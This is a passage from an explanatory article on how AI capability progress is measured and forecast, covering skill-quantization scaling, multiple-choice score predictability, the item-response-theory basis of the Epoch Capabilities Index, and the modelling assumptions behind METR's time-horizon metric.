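| 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
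| 50 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

After the first few skills, the steps are too small to see. The loss roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, so the points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. But the loss on text that needs the 50th skill stays at 1 while the network learns the first 49, then drops to 0 all at once.

Michaud and colleagues produced this pattern in real networks with an artificial task. The task had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The overall loss fell smoothly as a power of network size and of the amount of data. On each subtask, networks made almost no progress below some rough scale and succeeded above it.

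It is much less clear whether language models learn like this. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply between two sizes, but for most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most tokens need many skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that smooth learning might be a simpler assumption, and that some sharp drops could be noise, since they had not compared several seeds at each size.

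We can't answer the question from the shape of the overall curve, because several mechanisms produce similar curves. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes the Domino model as an alternative to the quantization model. Both assume discrete skills, but the quantization model implies that loss falls as a steeper power of model size than of training steps, while the Domino model implies the same power for both. *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes real models either.

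If the theory is even partly right, a smooth rise in a benchmark's average score is poor evidence that a particular dangerous skill will also develop gradually. An evaluator would have to separately track performance on the tasks that require that skill.

### Wrong options weaken the link with compute

Even on a single question, a score can be hard to predict from compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how a model's output becomes a multiple-choice score. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer, among everything it could write. Taking the exponential gives the probability itself. Dividing that by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share, and accuracy is 1 if that share is the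 largest and 0 otherwise.

They measured how strongly the result of each stage correlated with compute on each question, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 between compute and the log-probability of the correct answer. Taking the exponential to get a probability left rank correlations unchanged because it preserves order. After dividing this probability by the total for all the answer options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the resulting shares to Brier scores made little further difference, but converting them to accuracy weakened the correlation again.

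A hypothetical question shows why the division causes the problem. Suppose the probability of the correct answer doubles with each larger model, but the probabilities of the wrong options follow no such pattern.

| Model | Correct option | All wrong options | Strongest wrong option | Share of correct option | Marked correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 50% | Yes |
| Medium | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 25% | No |
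| Large | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 67% | Yes |

The medium model may have learned enough to raise the probability of one wrong option, but not enough to lower it again. Rescaling the share cannot put the three models in order of compute, because the share also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which compute predicts less well. An analyst forecasting the score on this question would need to forecast those probabilities too.

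The log-probability of the correct answer is easier to predict, but that is not enough reason for evaluators to report it. Du and colleagues point out that the correct and incorrect options can become more probable together as a model learns what answers usually look like. The log-probability would then improve steadily while the model still could not tell the correct option from the incorrect ones. Including the incorrect options makes the score harder to predict, but the score needs them to test knowledge.

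Averages over many questions are often easier to forecast, since fluctuations on individual questions partly cancel out. Three later studies forecast scores of this kind:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts pass rates on coding tests directly from training compute and the number of attempts. Its formula extends the double-logarithm line of Hu and colleagues, and extra attempts help more when training compute is larger.
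- *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Measures tailored to the task predicted it better than general loss or compute did.
- *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) goes from compute to the log-probability of answers, then to accuracy on each of 17 tasks, and finally to a combined score. For a model left out of the fitting, it predicted 0.384, and the actual score was 0.387.

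These results show that an average can be predictable, at least over the ranges tested. They don't contradict the finding about single questions, and they don't show that the skills behind the average improve smoothly.

### Telling a step from a steep slope

An experimenter can test for a real jump by training more models between two neighbouring sizes. If the score changes continuously with size, the score gap between neighbours shrinks towards zero as the sizes get closer, but if there is a jump, one gap stays large. Rescaling either axis with a continuous, increasing function can change the steepness and curvature of a trend, but it can't create or remove a jump.

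Suppose a model's odds of success triple with each doubling of compute. Two models on either side of the 50% point, with a 16-fold difference in compute, would score 10% and 90%, which looks like a jump. The 80-point gap would shrink to 50 points with a 4-fold difference, 27 with a 2-fold difference and 14 with a 1.4-fold difference. If the score truly stepped from 10% to 90%, the gap between models on either side of the step would be 80 points at all of these differences.

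The result is meaningful only if the metric has no cutoff and the experimenter knows what score guessing would give. Each size also needs several seeds, because a single run from each of two overlapping groups can look like a step. The experimenter should check individual questions or skills as well as the average.

The test has practical limits. Design choices such as the number of layers come in whole numbers, so nobody can train a model with two and a half layers. Training time can be divided more finely, and because each update usually changes the network only slightly, a change that looks sudden on a chart may turn out to be gradual when the experimenter saves copies more often. Hundreds of runs are affordable for tiny networks but far too expensive for the largest models, and results from tiny networks may not apply to the largest ones.

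A new model's results can also be surprising even when the curve has no step. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for each new model, the smooth curve in the example above could take success from 14% to 86% between one model and the next.

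## Placing AI models on one scale: the link function and what it decides

A benchmark can tell AI models apart only while they score between its floor and its ceiling, and on many benchmarks models move through that range within a year or two. To chart progress over a longer period, analysts have to put models that took different tests on one scale. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and they often solve it with item response theory, which infers each person's ability from their pattern of right and wrong answers. The theory needs a link function, an assumed curve that converts the gap between a person's ability and a question's difficulty into the chance of a correct answer. How far apart the models are on the final scale depends partly on that curve.

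### From answers to abilities

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. If a pupil has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

This is the logistic curve, so θ − b is the log-odds of a correct answer. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and pupils one and two units above it have chances of 73% and 88%. Nobody can observe θ or b, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded answers. Pupils who sat different papers can be compared as long as the papers share some questions or some pupils sat both.

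In the Rasch model, a given gap in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Suppose Anna's ability is 1 and Ben's is 0. On a question of difficulty 0, their odds of success are 2.7:1 and 1:1. On a question of difficulty 2, they are 0.37:1 and 0.14:1. Anna's odds are 2.7 times Ben's on both questions. Equal steps in ability have a definite meaning because each adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on any question, which is the additive structure of conjoint measurement.

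Real questions also differ in discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. The two-parameter model adds a slope a for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Anna's odds are only 1.6 times Ben's on a vaguely worded question with a slope of 0.5, but 7.4 times his on a sharper one with a slope of 2. The two-parameter model can fit more kinds of data, but one unit of ability now has a different effect on each question.

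### Ratings for games

Statisticians use almost the same equation for contests between players. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength s, and player A beats player B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times out of four. These strengths form a ratio scale, because a player with zero strength always loses and doubling a player's strength doubles her odds of winning against each opponent.

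A chess player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength, plus a constant. On this interval scale, a 100-point lead gives a 64% chance of winning (counting a draw as half a win), whether the players are beginners or masters. The odds of a player rated 2,800 against any given opponent are about 3,200 times those of a player rated 1,400, not twice as high.

If we replace the opponent with an exam question, the Bradley-Terry model becomes the Rasch model, with ability as the logarithm of strength. Suppose two AI models take a test of equally hard questions, and the first gets 50% right and the second 33%. Their odds of success are 1:1 and 1:2, so the first is twice as strong at answering these questions.

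The ratio of two contestants' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. Those odds are nearly all we want to know in chess, because being good at chess mostly means winning games. They tell us less about "capability", because they also depend on how finely the contest separates the contestants. If one baker makes slightly better bread than another, an expert judge might prefer her loaf 99 times out of 100, while ordinary customers prefer it 55 times out of 100. Her strength is then 99 times her rival's with the judge and about 1.2 times with the customers, although the loaves are the same. Similarly, a model that is twice as strong on a coding test need not be twice as good a programmer.

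### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter model to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the equation:

score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The researchers used average scores because developers often do not publish results on individual questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

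They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The fit minimised the squared errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

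Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current index now uses a Bayesian version of the model, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this choice of scale doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps between AI models. To be included, an AI model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, away from the floor and the ceiling.

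The table shows selected values from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, in which Claude Fable 5 had the highest score.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
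| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Each benchmark's slope determines how much a rise in its score counts. Epoch gives the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, to ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems). But a model needs to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

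### How the link sets the gaps

Suppose three successive models score 50%, 75% and 95% on the same benchmark. The table shows how far apart they are on the capability scale under four link functions. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios in the last column can be compared across rows.

| Link function | Gap from 50% to 75% | Gap from 75% to 95% | Later gap ÷ earlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
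| Straight line, clipped at 0% and 100% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| Logistic curve | 1.10 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.88 | 1.72 | 2.0 |

Progress slowed down with the straight line and sped up with the other links. All four are reasonable candidates. The earlier derivation for answers in which every token must be right gives the Gompertz curve. It doesn't justify the logistic curve, which test designers use mostly by convention.

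*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the logistic curve with the clipped straight line. Both curves predicted scores about equally well, with typical errors of about 10 percentage points and R² values (the share of the variation a model explains) of 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the line. Two statistical criteria, AIC and BIC, were each 18 points better for the logistic. That is strong support by the usual rules of thumb, but both criteria assume independent errors, and errors for models from the same developer are probably related. The data therefore don't clearly settle which link is right. Because the logistic is nearly straight in its middle range, the choice mostly affects gaps between models that depend on very high or very low scores.

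More data could in principle show which link function fits better. Suppose the same three models score 5%, 14% and 50% on a harder benchmark. With a straight-line link, the capability gap between the second and third models is 0.8 times the gap between the first and second on the easy benchmark, but 4 times on the hard one, so no single set of capabilities fits both. A logistic link fits all six scores if the hard benchmark is 2.94 units more difficult. The US Chess Federation similarly replaced Elo's original normal curve with a logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted.

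This reasoning works only if every benchmark has the same curve apart from its position and steepness. If the easy and hard benchmarks can each have any rising curve, we can space the three models however we like and still draw a curve through each set of scores. This looser approach, called Mokken scaling, only ranks the models. The assumption that benchmarks share a curve is doubtful for AI. For instance, if half the questions on a test are easy and the rest very hard, scores will rise, level off near 50%, and rise again.

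In practice, the index adds little information beyond the order of the models. Its values have a correlation with rank of about 0.97 across all models, and 0.99 among the 13 reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering) that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. Rank would be a poor measure of progress, because a developer could make it rise faster by releasing ten small upgrades instead of one large one. The high correlation doesn't prove that the index has this fault, since any scale that spaces models fairly evenly would correlate highly with rank. The correlation would be lower on a scale with very uneven spacing. For example, it would be only 0.73 if each of 13 models had twice the value of the one before.

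### What equal steps are supposed to mean

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. For example, when Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The *FAQ* also treats a change in the slope of the trend as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down.

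Under the fit, a ten-point gain adds the same amount to a model's log-odds of success on a given benchmark, wherever the model starts. It multiplies the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by about 2 on WeirdML. The fit doesn't show whether ten-point gains are equally impressive, because it contains no data on what impresses people.

The limited evidence doesn't favour the broader claim. In a version of the index that included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many people found the later step less impressive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that people noticed the later step less because developers released many models in between, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable. Either could be true, but the index can't show that the public was wrong.

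### The same problem in schools

Schools that follow children's mathematics from age 7 to age 14 can't give everyone the same test, so they link tests for neighbouring years through shared questions. This is called vertical scaling, and its results are known to depend heavily on the method. The gap between strong and weak pupils widens with age on some scales and narrows on others. Whether children's progress appears to slow as they grow older also depends on the scale. No outside standard shows which scale has equal units.

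The content of the tests also changes as pupils get older. A test for seven-year-olds is mostly arithmetic, while one for fourteen-year-olds contains a lot of algebra. A pupil who is especially good at algebra will seem to leap ahead when the tests start to include it, even if she is learning no faster than before.

The AI index has less data to deal with these problems. A school test may have hundreds of questions that thousands of pupils have answered, whereas the index treats each of a few dozen benchmarks as a single question. Designers also build new benchmarks around current models, because a test that all models pass or all models fail is of little use, and Epoch prefers benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Suppose capability grows by one unit a year and then slows to half a unit, while designers make their new tests twice as steep. Scores on the new tests would rise as quickly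 as scores on the old ones did. The slope parameter can correct for this only if enough models have informative scores on both old and new tests and the tests follow the same type of curve.

When random benchmarks were repeatedly dropped from the index, the estimated pace of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, around a central estimate of 0.55. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report publicly than on ones they don't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So there is no clear sign that developers inflate the result by training for particular tests. But dropping benchmarks at random would not reveal a gradual change in the kind of test that designers create.

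### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Such a change in the tests could explain the best-known finding from the index. Epoch AI reports that the frontier advanced by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The original statistical evidence for this break was modest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.95, just below the researchers' threshold of 2. When they applied their method to simulated data with no acceleration, they falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

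Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a stronger test. It fits eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checks how well each curve predicts later results. The index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a scale built from mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted each of these best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The findings held when Epoch adjusted for more frequent releases. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch notes that the WeirdML data include only about a year before reasoning models, and that the test's format, which allows five attempts and no outside tools, has not been a focus of recent training. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so Epoch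 warns that the acceleration may not extend to work whose quality is harder to check.

The index and the time horizon may both bend because the tests changed. Around the time reasoning models appeared, designers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models do best. The mix of tests affects the rankings. Claude models, for example, do better than the index predicts on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks released since 2024 also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of earlier benchmarks.

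METR's task set also joins two kinds of task. The easiest tasks are single actions that take people seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. Under the p^L rule, a small improvement per step changes the success rate more on a long project than on a short task. Models that improve steadily could therefore appear to improve faster once they move from the short tasks to the long ones. If so, the two measures do not independently confirm each other.

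This explanation is plausible but unproven. The slope parameter may have corrected for the steeper tests, which would leave the capability estimates accurate. Older benchmarks may also look less steep only because most models now score near their ceilings. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits the explanation, since no new kind of test enters that series, but it also fits Epoch's view that progress sped up in only some skills.

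Reasoning models do not fully explain the break in the index either, because the first ones appeared in September 2024, five months after it. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, but progress among non-reasoning models also sped up. Their best score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 in February 2025. These rates are rough. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone means the earlier rate could be anywhere from zero to 7 points a year.

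A change of scale could also remove the acceleration, as it could for any single rising series. Stretching the scale below about 128 by a factor of nearly two would make the trend roughly straight. Comparing how long the frontier and one developer took to cross the same range does not depend on the scale. The frontier needed 15 months to rise from GPT-4's 126.2 to 130, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek crossed that range in under eight months, rising from 124.6 in May 2024 to 133.1 that December. But DeepSeek was following the leaders, so this is only weak evidence about the frontier. To check for a change in the tests, an evaluator could run models from before and after 2024 on every question in a fixed, broad set of easy and hard questions.

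## Human working time as a yardstick

Ten points on the Epoch Capabilities Index mean nothing outside the index, so a manager cannot use them to decide what work to give a model. METR avoids this problem by tying its scale to human working time. If a model completes half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour, its time horizon is one hour. Although time is a ratio scale, a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, and tasks that take people longer are not necessarily harder for AI.

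### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, mostly finding values within the earlier margins of error. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. The shortest take people about a second, the longest more than 20 hours.
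2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. For 29% of tasks it has no usable times, so an expert estimates the length.
3. Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight.
4. For each AI model, METR fits a curve to the share of attempts that succeed.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

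where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The log-odds of success are then β(ln h − ln t), so this is the logistic curve of item response theory, with one important change. In the capabilities index, a computer infers each test's difficulty from the scores, whereas METR measures difficulty separately, as the logarithm of human time.

Solving the formula for P = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). Suppose h is 60 minutes. If β is 1, the odds of success are h / t, so the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is less than four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β was close to 1. METR mainly reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest level to estimate reliably.

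METR uses the logarithm of time, which assumes that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from five hours to ten. On a linear scale, adding a minute would have the same effect on a one-minute task as on a 600-minute task.

People's working times also tend to differ by multiples, so METR averages them with geometric means. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, which is twice the faster time and half the slower. The ordinary average is 2.5 hours. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%. Every model's horizon would rise by roughly as much, but the rate at which horizons double would barely change, as with any error that multiplies all the lengths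 by a constant. A percentage error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and the lengths of most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon was several times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

### When better answers shorten the horizon

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon METR had measured, at 12 hours. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how much this figure depended on the fitted curve. He changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

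This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. Real models occasionally fail them, and a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts heavily against the fit. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter, so it drops below 80% earlier and reaches 50% later. The altered version of Opus 4.6 is at least as good as the real one on every task, yet it has a shorter 50% horizon, so the metric ranks the two in the wrong order. Barry saw a large effect only for Opus 4.6, probably because few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate falls to 50%.

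Barry then fitted about a dozen alternatives to the same results. Some curves allowed for occasional failure on easy tasks, some treated failure like death in a survival study, and others used no fixed formula. The resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. He also removed one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted its results from the remaining tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about a model.

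The task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks look very long only because of such errors, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models. With METR's curve, a rough correction reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a shared slope, it reduced the horizon from a little over 8 hours to 7 hours 51 minutes. Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

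The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few public machine-learning tasks, and its horizon fell to about seven hours when Barry left out all the public tasks. METR's margins of error reflect this sensitivity. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Such errors matter less for the long-term trend, because horizons have grown from seconds to hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a 40% overestimate puts a model about three and a half months ahead of the trend.

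### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

On a logarithmic axis, going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether this is right, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible function f of it:

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log₂ t),

where α is an AI model's ability and β is the same for all of them. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and the only restriction on its shape is that it never falls. If METR's assumption were correct, f would be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found that it was close to straight for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. AI models find tasks in this range about equally hard, although some take people 15 times as long as others. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to get from 3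 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

They also built a fuller version in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and tasks from the same family resemble each other. The data suggested this was necessary. If length alone determined a model's chance of success, repeated attempts at a task should all have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%.

To test both versions, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used four scores, including the Brier and logarithmic scores, and weighted the tasks in three ways. On all 12 measures, both versions did better on average than a logistic curve with a shared slope. Much of the improvement came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincided, so the correction changes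 the earlier part of the trend more than the latest estimates.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend two checks for any scale anchored to an outside quantity. The first, predictiveness, is whether the quantity predicts which tasks an AI model will fail. Human time does this well across METR's tasks as a whole but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. The second, comparability, is whether the same increase in the quantity adds the same difficulty everywhere on the scale. Human time fails this check because a tenfold increase in task length adds much less difficulty in the 2 to 30 minute range than elsewhere.

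They also compared METR's horizons with the abilities (α) from their fuller version. After they rescaled the abilities to match METR's logarithmic axis, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996), a closer match than the one between METR's horizons and their own corrected horizons. METR's straight line ignores the flat stretch, so its figures resemble a general ability score expressed in minutes. That makes them suitable for tracking progress, but less suitable for a manager who wants to know how long a task she can delegate to a model with a horizon of a few minutes.

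### Hours or doublings

Even if the logarithm of human time predicted AI success perfectly, we wouldn't know whether to measure progress in hours or doublings. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. We would expect this if task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a test has ten tasks of one minute, ten of two minutes, ten of four minutes and so on. A model that masters one more length gains ten marks and doubles its horizon. If new models master one more length every six months, scores rise linearly and horizons grow exponentially, although both describe the same improvement.

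The exponential curve may therefore reflect how human working time grows with difficulty as much as how AI improves. If people need twice as long for each step up in difficulty, a model that advances by equal steps will double its horizon each time. The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR timed.

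Reading the horizon as proportional to capability leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. On a linear reading, this 7-hour gain is larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, whatever the unit or zero point. On the 80% horizon, the gain is only about 40% as large as all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe of a single update.

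A defender of the linear reading can reply, as Sinha and colleagues do, that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that completes two-hour tasks does work worth twice as much per task as one that completes one-hour tasks. This is a reasonable argument about economic value, but it depends on which tasks need doing. Suppose a model can take over all tasks up to its horizon. Firm A has ten tasks of each length (1, 2, 4 and 8 hours), while firm B has 80, 40, 20 and 10 tasks of those lengths, respectively.

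| Horizon rises | Extra hours of work replaced, firm A | Extra hours of work replaced, firm B |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 hour to 2 | 20 | 80 |
| From 2 hours to 4 | 40 | 80 |
| From 4 hours to 8 | 80 | 80 |

Each doubling of the horizon is worth twice as much to firm A as the one before, so a linear axis suits firm A. Firm B values every doubling equally, so a logarithmic axis is right for it.

A longer horizon may also not save proportionally more labour for practical reasons. METR warns that people can't simply hand over all tasks below the 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also needn't double the amount of automation, since a more capable model may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix. Prices are not a reliable guide either, since OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price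 and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance programming jobs. Kwa expected price to be a decent substitute for hours of work and says he still can't explain the result.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

METR chose the logistic curve because it is simple and fits well, not because of a theory about how AI models fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed such a theory. He suggested that an AI model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

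P(success) = 2^(−t / h).

This is the earlier rule p^L, with L measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that completes half of one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks.

The table compares Ord's formula with METR's for a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 1.

| Task length | Success, METR's curve | Success, constant risk |
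|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 0.4% |

The two curves are similar for tasks up to two hours and very different for long ones. Ord judged that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter fewer, though he didn't run a formal comparison. Under his formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they first reached 50%.

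METR's tasks can't confirm forecasts like this. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Any published figure for such high reliability therefore depends on the assumed curve.

Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in February 2026 that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on (quoted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Zhao argues that the curve cannot show this, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model never fails at half of the tasks, while its success rate on the rest halves with every ten minutes of task length. Its overall success rate is 75% at 10 minutes, 62.5% at 20 and 56% at 30. Each loss is proportionally smaller than the last (25%, 17%, 10%), although the risk per minute is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned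 this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether the risk of failure per minute is constant within a task. If it is, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successes at one hour are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours. Zhao found that, for leading models, two successes at one hour were typically as likely as one success at about 1.4 hours in METR's current data, and 1.3 hours in an earlier release.

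This suggests rising risk, but the evidence is weak. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times in the current data, none of the ten leading models differed clearly from constant risk. The calculation also assumes that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. Difficulty for AI might instead rise faster than human time across tasks, even if risk stays constant within each task. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

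### Average tasks and average success

Tasks of equal length vary in difficulty, which also affects what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from the average success rate over all tasks of that length. Suppose half of the one-hour tasks are easy for a model, with log-odds of success of 4, and half are hard, with log-odds of 0. The model would succeed on 98% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, or 74% overall. On a task of typical difficulty, midway between them with log-odds of 2, it would succeed 88% of the time. One hour is therefore within the model's 80% horizon under the first definition but beyond it under the second. The two definitions give the same 50% horizon, because at that point easier tasks raise the average as much as harder tasks lower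 it.

Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones. He claimed that METR's figure of 15 minutes was for typical tasks and therefore greatly overstated the model's reliability. Kwa and Barry replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so its figure is closer to the average over random tasks. Moss accepted that he had described METR's method wrongly, but still doubted that its figure matches that average.

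Barry had built a similar statistical model, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real differences in difficulty. He noted that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times. For someone who wants to delegate a random task, the average is the relevant definition, but the current data don't allow even a rough estimate of it.

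### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss also asked whether the data show the shape of progress over time. He fitted four paths for AI ability, where a straight line means that the time horizon grows exponentially. All four fitted METR's recent results almost equally well. The table shows when each path would reach horizons of one month and 125 years of work, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with AI that can fully automate programming.

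| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
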